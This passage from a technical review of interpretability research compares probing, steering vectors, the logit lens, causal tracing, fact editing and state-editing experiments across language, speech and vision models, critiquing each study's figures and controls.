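The first two matches are weak support because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each peak. The fitted values also disagree. The fit for Phi-4 requires more than 14 remaining layers, and the same requirement in Qwen2.5-Omni would rule out steering from layer 13 on, well before the measured peak. For Phi-4, the formula reaches its maximum at layer 16 and falls to zero at layer 17, which is oddly abrupt for a gradual loss of room. A real test would fit θ and τ on two of the models and use those values to predict the whole curve of the third.

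The formula missed MiniCPM's peak by nine layers even after fitting. Wang and colleagues suspect that a third factor prevents steering in early layers, no matter how readable the emotion is there. This would happen if later layers undid early edits, but the study did not measure whether edits survived. The measured peak may also mean little, because one of the 36 layers would have the highest score even if steering worked at none of them. Steering MiniCPM toward joy at four layers together raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero (−0.064 to 0.122).

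This also weakens the claim that steering works best in the same zone in every model. The three steering peaks are 48%, 54% and 74% of the way through the network. Three layers picked at random would be at least this close together about one time in six. Without MiniCPM, the claim rests on two peaks that are a quarter of the network apart.

### Speech models

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, compared probing and steering in three speech recognisers, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, each with 24 encoder layers. They wanted to reduce the extra errors that the models make for some groups of speakers, so they steered recordings from one group toward a group with fewer errors. The relation between the probe and steering rankings of layers depended on the case:

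| Model and attribute | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex or gender | 9 | 23 | 0.00 |
| HuBERT, age | 13 | 12 | 0.64 |

Layer 23 is late in Whisper's encoder, but the encoder's output then passes through the decoder's layers. HuBERT has no decoder, and its steering success peaks in the middle of the encoder. Both results fit the idea that an edit needs later layers to act through, but two cases are too few to establish it.

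Bourrel and colleagues also followed some edits through the network. In Wav2Vec2, an edit at layer 4 raised the share of male speakers' clips that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%. By the last layer, the share had fallen to 40.6%, close to the 39.7% without steering. In HuBERT, an edit at layer 12 from teenagers toward people in their forties lasted to the last layer, where the probe gave the older group an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.32 without steering.

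The edit that faded came from a probe's weights, and the one that lasted was a difference of means, as in the story experiments. But in Whisper, an edit from a probe's weights also lasted to the end of the encoder, so the type of vector can't fully explain the difference. The Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT edits also differ in model, attribute and layer.

Steering had little effect on recognition. Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings that were promising or otherwise informative, and none lowered the error rate by more than 0.7 percentage points. Differences this small make any ranking of steering layers noisy, which could explain some of the low correlations. The error rate is also an indirect measure of steering success, because moving a recording's activations toward another group's average does not necessarily make the words easier to recognise.

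## Steering and editing that work where nothing can be read

Neither a failed edit nor a successful one shows whether a layer has the information. In the XOR network, a borrowed vector worked before the network had computed the answer, and trained language models provide many more examples of successful edits at layers that lack the information.

### Function vectors

Most of the cases come from *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which tested function vectors. A function vector is a difference-of-means vector for a task, such as giving the past tense of a verb. To make one, the study ran 15 words through a model twice, once after five worked examples and once in a bare prompt such as "The past tense of walk is". The vector is the average last-token activation with the examples minus the average without them. Adding it at the last token of a new bare prompt should make the model behave as if it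 had seen the examples.

The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capital cities and translation into Spanish. It used six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight differently worded templates, and testing each template's vector on the other seven gave 4,032 pairs across all tasks and models. Most vectors also worked on other wordings. In the base Llama model, past-tense vectors produced the right answer 89% of the time on their own template and 79% on the others.

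The study also applied the logit lens to the unsteered bare prompts and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens. According to its abstract, steering works best at layers 2 to 8, while the lens can read answers only at layers 28 to 32. The average gap is smaller than that suggests, because the best steering layer averaged about 11 in the Llama models and 13 in Mistral, which all have 32 layers, and 21 in Gemma, which has 42. Where the study could measure both, the best steering layer and the first layer where the lens could read the answer were a median of 12 layers apart. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, for example, steering toward past-tense answers such as "walked" worked best at about layer 14, but the lens could not read those answers until layer 24.

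### Counting the unreadable cases

Some answers never became readable at all. The study sorted its 72 combinations of task and model by whether steering and the lens each passed 10% accuracy at their best layer:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not read the answer | 10 | 1 |

The study had expected the reverse, with many answers that the lens could read and steering could not produce.

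The imbalance of 10 to 3 depends on whether accuracy is averaged over templates or taken from the best one. By the study's definition, steering works if its average accuracy over the eight templates passes 10%, but the counts match the figures for the best template. In the base Llama model, steering toward hypernyms (the category a word belongs to) counts as working because one template reached 40%, although the average was 8.5%. Applying the stated rule to the paper's tables gives 9 and 8 instead of 10 and 3. Three of those 8 cases come from a sentiment task in which the lens only has to choose between positive and negative, so passing 10% there is uninformative.

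Scoring may also account for some of the unreadable cases. The largest gap for capital cities was in the base Llama model, where steering at layer 4 reached 88% with the best template and the lens never passed 5.6%. But the lens was applied to unsteered runs, and without steering this model named the right capital only 8% of the time, so the lens may have scored low because the model was rarely going to give the right answer.

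When the study applied the lens to steered runs of the same model, the right capital still reached the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. For naming a word's first letter, the maximum was 3.5%. This is odd, because after the last layer the lens returns the model's own prediction for the next token. If steering makes the model write the right answer next, that answer must appear in the lens output at the last layer, provided that the study included that layer for steered runs, as it did for unsteered ones.

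The likely explanation is that the two tests checked different token positions for the answer. For capitals, steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens succeeded only if the answer's first token came immediately. If the model writes a quotation mark or a line break before the answer, steering succeeds and the lens fails. For first letters, the study checked three tokens, and a single letter can easily appear in them by chance. Three of the ten unreadable cases come from that task.

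In Mistral, by contrast, the lens could often decode the steered answer. For object colours, the lens's best score in the instruction-tuned version rose from 1% without steering to 92% with it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* suggests that function vectors write answers into Mistral's activations but redirect the computation in Llama and Gemma. The same difference would also appear if Mistral gave its answer immediately more often than the other models. Scoring steering only on the next token would help distinguish these explanations.

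### What the probes could have found

The study also trained nonlinear probes on the unsteered activations and tested them on new words. For each probe, it trained a control probe on the same activations with the answers randomly reassigned. A probe counted as successful only if it scored above 10% and beat its control by at least 5 percentage points. Probes succeeded in five of the ten unreadable cases. The clearest case was first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where the probe had the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for its control.

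The study describes the other five as invisible to every decoder it tried, but its test could hardly have detected most of them. Three involve object colours, and there are only about eight colours, so a probe can get nearly every answer into its top ten by always listing the common ones. Its twin can do the same. In the base Gemma model, the probe failed to beat its twin even though the lens found the right colour 73% of the time.

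Another of the five involves synonyms. These probes learn their output weights from scratch, so they cannot learn to predict a word that never occurs as an answer in training. This probably explains why the probe scored 0% on past tenses in the base Mistral model, where the lens had the right token in its top ten every time. Billa's nonlinear probe avoided the problem by using the model's own output matrix. The remaining case is first letters in the base Llama model, where the probe scored 33% and its twin 31%.

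There is little evidence that steering can produce answers that no decoder could find anywhere in the network. There is much better evidence that steering works many layers before the lens can decode the answer, because that evidence includes tasks where the lens decodes the answer well at later layers.

### Answer vectors and task vectors

This seems to contradict Billa, who found that steering in Gemma-2-2B worked only in late layers, where the lens could already read answers. Both studies used differences of means, but their averages leave different things behind. Suppose that the activation at the last token is roughly a sum:

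h = task + answer + everything else

Billa's "Paris" vector came from comparing similar prompts with different answers, so the task mostly cancels out and the answer remains. A function vector comes from comparing the same questions with and without examples. Because the answers vary across questions, no single answer dominates the average, which mainly reflects the difference between doing the task and not doing it.

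The output matrix alone can turn an answer vector into a word, so the vector works at layers where it already points toward the right token. A task vector contains no particular answer, so it has to be present before later layers combine it with the word in the prompt. This account fits the subtraction test by Shih and colleagues, in which task vectors had to stay in the residual stream until past the middle of the network.

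The account also explains why few of the top tokens were correct when the study multiplied function vectors by the output matrix. Those tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average at most 3.5% of the top 50 were correct outputs for the task. A vector that turns "walk" into "walked" and "go" into "went" is unlikely to encode the right answer for every verb.

Billa's study also includes an example of early steering in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where a difference-of-means vector for refusing requests worked at the middle layer. Billa attributes this to how well the direction separated the prompts there, with a score of 0.988. But Billa's linear probes also scored well on the factual tasks at layers where steering failed, so good separation may not be enough. More likely, refusal resembles a task, and later layers can carry it out in whatever words suit the prompt.

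The two studies differ in other ways as well:

| | Billa | *Steerable but Not Decodable* |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | the raw difference vector | the best of at least eight strengths, from 0.5 to 5 times the raw vector |
| Prompt | often has a right answer that the vector must displace | bare, and the model often fails without help |
| Success | rise in the probability of one token | answer appears within several tokens |

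All three differences make it easier for function vectors to succeed. Choosing the best strength and layer after seeing the scores also inflates weak results. These differences could explain part of the disagreement about layers, because Billa's answer vectors might have worked at layer 13 with stronger steering.

Billa's general rule can't be right as stated. It predicts that difference-of-means steering fails wherever the lens cannot read the answer, but function vectors are differences of means and they succeed there. The rule may still hold for vectors that carry one answer, so the success of function vectors does not show that steering usually bypasses the directions the output matrix reads.

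Neither study explains why later layers would act on an instruction added in the middle of the network but not on an answer added there. A researcher could test the account above directly with one model and one set of prompts. They would make one vector for "name the capital" and another for "Paris", add each at every layer with the same relative strength, and score both by the next token. If the account is right, the instruction vector should work best in the middle layers and the answer vector near the output.

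### Causal tracing

An older form of this puzzle arose in work on editing facts in a model's weights. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which locates a fact, and ROME, which changes it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing helps choose where to apply ROME.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The researcher then keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one token and one layer, or a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back, so if the probability recovers to 0.46, the effect is about 0.5. A large effect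 means that the restored activations carry enough information about the subject to bring back the answer.

Meng and colleagues found that the effects were largest, on average, in early MLP layers. ROME therefore edits the MLP weights in one of these layers, by default layer 6 of the 28 in GPT-J. In one example, the edit makes the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

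Individual facts can differ widely from the averages. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and for many of them tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 instead of the layers researchers normally edit. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to those facts should work better at the layers tracing identified.

For each fact, they made the edit at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor could predict:

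| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Tracing therefore adds 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer already predicts. This comparison is a little unfair to tracing, though, because averages were above 96% at eight of the nine layers, which left hardly any variation for it to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, where edits almost have to fail, wherever the fact is. ROME writes the new answer at the subject's last token, and after the final layer no attention remains to carry it to the end of the prompt.

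Their further experiments gave tracing more chances to help by using four editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer on a noised subject, the task most similar to tracing itself.

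Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, so many layers could store a fact even if only some happen to do so. This is plausible because ROME searches for an MLP output that will make the model give the new answer, then changes the weights to produce that output. A successful edit shows that the rest of the network responds to this output, but not that the old fact was stored where the edit was made.

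### Tracing and editing in diffusion language models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the comparison in models that fill in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. Park and Jo moved a window of four edited layers through each model and compared edit success with the tracing effect at the same depth. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working much deeper. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch is unlikely to come from a flaw specific to tracing.

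The 0.98 correlation does not contradict the results for GPT-J, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, and two averages that both fall with depth will correlate strongly. Tracing could still be useless for choosing a layer for a particular fact, which is the use Hase and colleagues tested.

The token with the largest tracing effects can also differ from the best token to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, tracing effects were largest at the subject's first token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the subject's last token.

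Edit success can vary greatly at the same location. In LLaDA, it fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers. The editing method had optimised for the case where every answer token was masked, but LLaDA fills in the tokens gradually. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the optimisation, success on four-token answers rose to 73% at the same layers. The low success rate was therefore largely due to the method rather than the choice of layers.

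### Patches through a dormant pathway

Copying activations between runs can mislead in a similar way if the researcher copies only one direction instead of the whole vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion. Three hidden neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose that a network with input x sets them to (x, x, 0) and computes its output as

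y = neuron 1 + 2 · neuron 3

The network ignores neuron 2, and neuron 3 is dormant because it is always 0. Now take a run with x = 0 and copy parts of the hidden state from a run with x = 1:

| What is copied | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

Copying neuron 2 or neuron 3 alone has no effect, but copying the direction that combines them reproduces the other run's output exactly. The difference between the runs along this direction comes from neuron 2, and the patch adds half of it to neuron 3, which feeds into the output. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the network gets x from this direction, although it normally uses only neuron 1.

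Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disputed the label in a 2024 reply, arguing that sensible explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, and that the examples found in real models came from how the patches were trained and evaluated. The objection matters for anyone using the definition to reject a result, but it doesn't change the three-neuron arithmetic, where a successful patch used a route that the network never uses on its own.

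Copying the whole hidden state avoids the problem here because it sets neuron 3 to 0, as in any ordinary run. Adding a steering vector can still cause the problem, since it can push activity into directions that are normally inactive.

### Nonlinear maps that fit any algorithm

A method that can change activations in more complicated ways will succeed more often, but its success may be weaker evidence about the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

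The test starts from a variable that the algorithm computes on the way to its answer, such as whether two inputs are equal. The researcher trains an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher copies them from a run with activation h′ into a run with activation h, then converts back:

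h (edited) = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h′))

If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, this counts as evidence that the layer holds the variable. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that every layer gives different inputs different activations and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that produces it. The first condition lets φ recover the exact input from the activation and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed. The second lets φ select an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore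 carry out the algorithm's computation even if the network does not.

In practice, maps of limited power were enough. One experiment used a small three-layer network that compares two pairs of inputs and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. The results of the separate comparisons became much harder to swap at the third layer with linear maps, but swaps with nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly at all three layers, so whether the curve over layers showed a change depended on the map. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% on an untrained, randomly initialised network.

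The same happened in language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy followed the model's own progress on the task more closely than the nonlinear maps' accuracy did.

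The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss information the model stores nonlinearly, while a sufficiently flexible map can succeed even when the information isn't there. This also complicates Billa's proposal that nonlinear methods might steer a model in layers where only a nonlinear probe can read the answer, because a flexible learned edit that worked there might have done the missing computation itself.

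Testing a map on new examples of the same kind does not rule this out, because the maps for untrained models passed that test too. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

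## Whether the model computes from the value that was read or edited

The first layer where an edit or a probe succeeds doesn't establish when a model knows something. An edit can succeed where the information is missing and fail where it is present. Probes often succeed many layers before edits do, as they did for the sums in Gemma-2-2B and for the count in the vision transformer's CLS token. But the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, and even a value that is in the activation may have no effect on the answer. Better evidence that a model knows something at a layer would be that later layers take the value from there and compute with it.

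### Where a probe's accuracy comes from

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to tag words with their part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A language model has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

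selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes scored almost the same on real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising.

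Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. These are the results for the linear probe, with an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors for comparison:

| | Untrained network | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tags | 96.3% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Random tags | 75.7% | 71.2% | 65.2% |
| Selectivity | 20.6 | 26.0 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are more accurate than probes on layer 2 but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer 1 probes rely more on the identity of the word, which is easier to read close to the input.

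A rise in selectivity from one layer to the next doesn't necessarily mean that the property has become easier to read. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy on real tags fell slightly, and selectivity rose only because word identity became harder to read, which lowered accuracy on random tags by 6 points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is too strong a conclusion when comparing layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection, having found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a simple lookup table solves the control task as well as any method can, so the task may have little in common with real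 language.

A simpler control shuffles the labels among the training examples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did this with probes for the correctness of medical answers. The score fell from 0.71–0.77 to an average of 0.488, where 0.5 is chance. The best layer still reached 0.622 in one case, so a researcher who picks the best layer using real labels should compare it with the best layer using shuffled labels.

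Shuffling the labels destroys every link between activations and labels, including misleading ones, so it can't show which link the probe used. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes for which of two numbers is larger passed this test on untrained language models, scoring 0.86 to 0.89 while probes with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. The held-out pairs reused individual numbers from the training pairs, so the probes could learn a value for each number from its token.

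Random labels are even less informative when a probe might be doing the computation itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. A probe with its own attention layer was right 88.0% of the time, a linear probe 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels 28.2%. The paper concludes that the attention probe reads out information and does no extra computation. But random labels contain no rule that carries over to new questions, so even a probe that could work out the answers itself would score at chance when trained on them. Hewitt and Liang's random tags avoid this problem because each word keeps its tag in the test set.

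Another option is to compare the trained network with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes on every layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. For the sentiment of film reviews, all BERT layers beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The onset for parts of speech therefore moves from the first layer to the middle of the network when the baseline changes from guessing to a random network. The paper notes that the early layers still contain the information, because the token embeddings already reveal much of it and random layers pass it on.

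The results were similar for geography. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the embeddings of place names predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through layers with random weights lowered this to about 0.38, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. If a probe succeeds at layer 0 because the embeddings already carry the information, we can infer very little from its onset about when the model computes anything.

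### Readable values that the answer hardly needs

A value that passes all these controls may still not affect the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this by removing the information a probe can read and checking whether the model's predictions change. It finds that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the information for its main task.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied this approach to small transformers trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket still open. Probes could also read the depth of nesting (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example) and, less well, the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. The researchers removed the directions the distance probe used and, for comparison, the same number of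 random directions. The main model has two layers and 64 numbers per vector. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open.

| Directions removed | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance directions | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| Random directions | 19.7 | 30.1 | 48.5 | 62.5 | 75.1 |

Removing eight distance directions barely reduced accuracy, while removing eight random ones reduced it by nearly half. The models did need one attention connection. When Sharma and colleagues stopped the closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket in the second layer, accuracy fell by 96.7 points on harder versions of the task. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

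Distance is a weak example of a readable but unused value, because it was barely readable. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distance and an R² of −0.17. Depth is a better example, with an R² between 0.71 and 0.89 on the harder versions, and removing it did not lower accuracy. However, accuracy here only measures whether the model closes the right type of bracket. It would not measure any damage to other predictions that depend on depth, such as whether the string can end.

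The directions may also matter elsewhere in the network. The probes read the output of the last layer, and if the researchers removed the directions there too, only the output matrix could have been affected. Sharma and colleagues also removed the corresponding components from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. With eight dimensions removed, the share of attention on the right bracket fell by 0.78. They conclude that attention probably uses this information. A comparison with random directions would help here as well, since eight dimensions are a substantial part of such a small model.

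Some parts of a probe can matter more than others. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into features and ranked these in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's weights, and the other how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both. They then removed 16 features at a time:

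| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that best match the probe's weights shifted the probe three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. Much of what moves this probe therefore has little influence on the model's answer. Removing the probe's whole direction still flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does matter. The features that contribute most to the probe's output flipped almost as many. Tiwari and colleagues chose these features without using the model's answers, and their selection took into account how strongly each feature fires. The study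 is good evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, though here the probe's output was a fair guide.

### Reading and steering without the image

In models that take images, a probe and a steering test can both succeed even when the model's answers don't depend on the picture. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view, and gave it two opposite answers to choose from. They then repeated the questions with a blank grey image.

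| Relation | Probe | Model, real image | Model, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe read above or below more easily than any other relation, although the model's own accuracy was not far above 50%. Amplifying the vertical direction in layers 20 to 24 raised that accuracy to 79%. The same edit raised accuracy by 19.1 points with the grey image and 20.5 with the real one, so almost none of the gain depended on the image's content. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model had knowledge it failed to use.

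Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe reads the model's habit of answering "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed habit would be the same for both kinds of question, so a probe couldn't use it to tell them apart. Always guessing the more common answer, "below", would score only 69%, compared with the probe's 94%. The probe may also be using the wording of the questions, since a lamp, for example, is more likely to be above a table than below it. The model's own answers also suggest that wording matters. Averaged over the two kinds of question, its accuracy was about 70% both with and without the image, whereas always answering "above" would give 50%. Training a probe on activations from the grey-image runs would show how much of the 94% comes from the picture.

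The model uses the image for "in front or behind", but in the wrong direction. It did worse than chance with the real image and moved back toward chance without it. Steering along the depth direction made the correct relation easier to read in all eight models tested, but moved the answers the wrong way in seven. A success curve that counts only changes in the intended direction would record the edits in those seven models as failures, even though later layers respond to them.

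### Probes limited to directions that later layers respond to

When a probe reads well but steers badly, the problem may be its direction, because ordinary probe training does not favour directions that later layers respond to. Shafran and Geva's restricted probes, which they call causal probes, are meant to correct this, and they improved steering.

Few directions in the residual stream have much effect on the output. Shafran and Geva measured how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each direction and calculated the effective number of directions this sensitivity is spread across. The median was between 23 and 47 in their four models, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and only 8 to 13 in early layers. For a step of the same length, difference-of-means vectors had 90% more capacity to move the output than random directions, while ordinary probes had 38% more.

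To train a causal probe, they average the sensitivity over a concept's examples and over the current and next seven token positions, then keep the most sensitive directions. After each training step, they project the probe's weights back onto those directions. These probes steered better than ordinary ones and lost only about 3 points of accuracy at detecting concepts.

If a probe can read a concept almost as well from 128 directions as from several thousand, the information must also be available in directions that affect the output. Part of the gap between reading and editing therefore comes from the probe, and a layer where steering with an ordinary probe fails may still hold the concept in a form that later layers can use.

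However, later layers can respond to an edit without using the edited value. Shafran and Geva estimated the effect of adding a vector for green at each position in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The estimated increase in the probability of answering "green" was 3.2 times as large at the word "green" as at the final position. But that word describes Box B, so if the model had treated the edit as a change to Box B's colour, its answer about Box A should have stayed the same.

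### Editing a running state

Shih and colleagues built a task in which using an edited value has consequences that a push toward one answer would not produce. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 28 layers, to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each move. One version of the task uses the quaternion group Q8, whose eight elements are 1, i, j, k and their negatives. They multiply as follows:

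i·j = k, j·k = i, k·i = j, i·i = j·j = k·k = −1

Swapping two different letters changes the sign, so j·i = −k. The possible moves are i, j, −i and −j, and each new state is the move multiplied by the old state. The letter in the current state doesn't depend on the order of the moves, but the sign does, so the model has to keep track of it. The prompts replace these symbols with arbitrary letters. A second version uses D8, the symmetry group of a square, which also has eight states but a different rule for the sign.

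Suppose the state starts at 1 and the moves are i and then j. The first move gives i·1 = i and the second gives j·i = −k, so the model writes −k. The researchers leave that text as it is but edit the activation at the token for the sign, at the input to layer 12:

h (edited) = h + P·(μ(+k) − μ(−k))

Here μ is the average activation in each state, and P keeps only the part that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace built from the differences between the two signs. The written state is still −k, but the activation now corresponds to +k. The next move shows which of the two the model computes from:

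| Next move | No edit | Computing from +k | Output pushed toward minus | Output pushed toward plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | i·(−k) = +j | i·k = −j | −j | +j |
| j | j·(−k) = −i | j·k = +i | −i | +i |

A model that computes from the edited state should write a minus after move i and a plus after move j, whereas an edit that only pushes the output toward one sign would get just one of the two right.

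On held-out sequences, the model's next sign agreed with the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. With edits of the same rank in random directions or outside the subspace, it agreed about 2% of the time. The 16 dimensions were more than needed, since one direction was enough in Q8 and two in D8.

Shih and colleagues added two controls. One, the move-swap control, keeps the edited state fixed and varies the next move. Its score is the share of signs that fit the actual move minus the share that would fit the other move, so an edit that imposed one fixed sign would score zero. The score was 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8.

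The conflicting-continuation control tests whether a transplanted activation already contains the next state. This is possible because all the moves are in the prompt from the start, so the model might compute the next state early and store it with the current one. The researchers took activations from runs where the same state led to a different sign. For example, they might take +k from a run where the next move was j, which leads to +i, and insert it where the next move is i. A model that copies the old continuation would write a plus, and a model that applies the current move would write −j. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and the old continuation in the rest.

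Because the sign has only two values, these scores overlap. A move-swap score of 0.57 means that about 79% of the signs were right and 21% wrong, nearly the same as in the main test. The controls rule out simpler explanations, but they are not separate measurements of how well the edit works. They also leave open the possibility that the edit makes the model reverse whatever sign it was about to write. Such an edit would pass every test, because in both groups flipping the sign of the state always flips the sign of the next state. Editing the letter as well, say from −k to −i, would be a stricter test, because the effect on the next sign would then depend on the move.

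Two comparison models show that a probe's success in reading a value proves little here about whether the model computes from it. One was the original model, and the other was trained on the same sequences with only the final state as its target. Probes could read the current sign perfectly in all three models, since it is the token in the text. But in the two comparison models, the next sign after an edit matched the edited state no more often than chance. In Q8, there was also almost no evidence that these models could work out the next state, because probes for it reached only 54% and 52%.

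The main result also held in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% in Q8 and 94% in D8. Agreement was lower when the Qwen model wrote the whole series of states by itself, at 66% in Q8 and 90% in D8. In that setting, the model's final answer followed the edited state in 72% of cases in Q8 and 85% in D8. This may be partly because the model can read back the altered state it has just written.

The researchers also traced how the edited sign reaches the next state. In Q8, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. The connection runs from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next sign. In D8, the effect depended on several connections, and blocking four removed 69% of it. Probes in Q8 could read the next sign only in the last layers, which fits a transfer at layer 22 followed by the computation. Here, the late rise in readability probably does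 mark the point where the model computes the next sign.

### Steering vectors under a similar test

A steering vector can succeed nearly as often as such an edit while making a very different change. Shih and colleagues also steered the Q8 model with function vectors built from the outputs of a few attention heads. These produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out examples, compared with 80% for editing the state. But the added vector was 2.2 times as long as the state edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. This comparison can't rule out that later layers convert the vector into the same state.

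Ordinary language tasks have no known rule for updating a state, so Shih and colleagues ran a weaker test on them. They asked whether a successful steering vector recreates the activation the model produces when it does the task normally. They used the experiment described earlier, in which a vector restores a task after they shuffled the answers in the worked examples. The table gives each intervention's gain as a share of the gain from copying the final token's activations from the correct prompt at that layer and all later ones.

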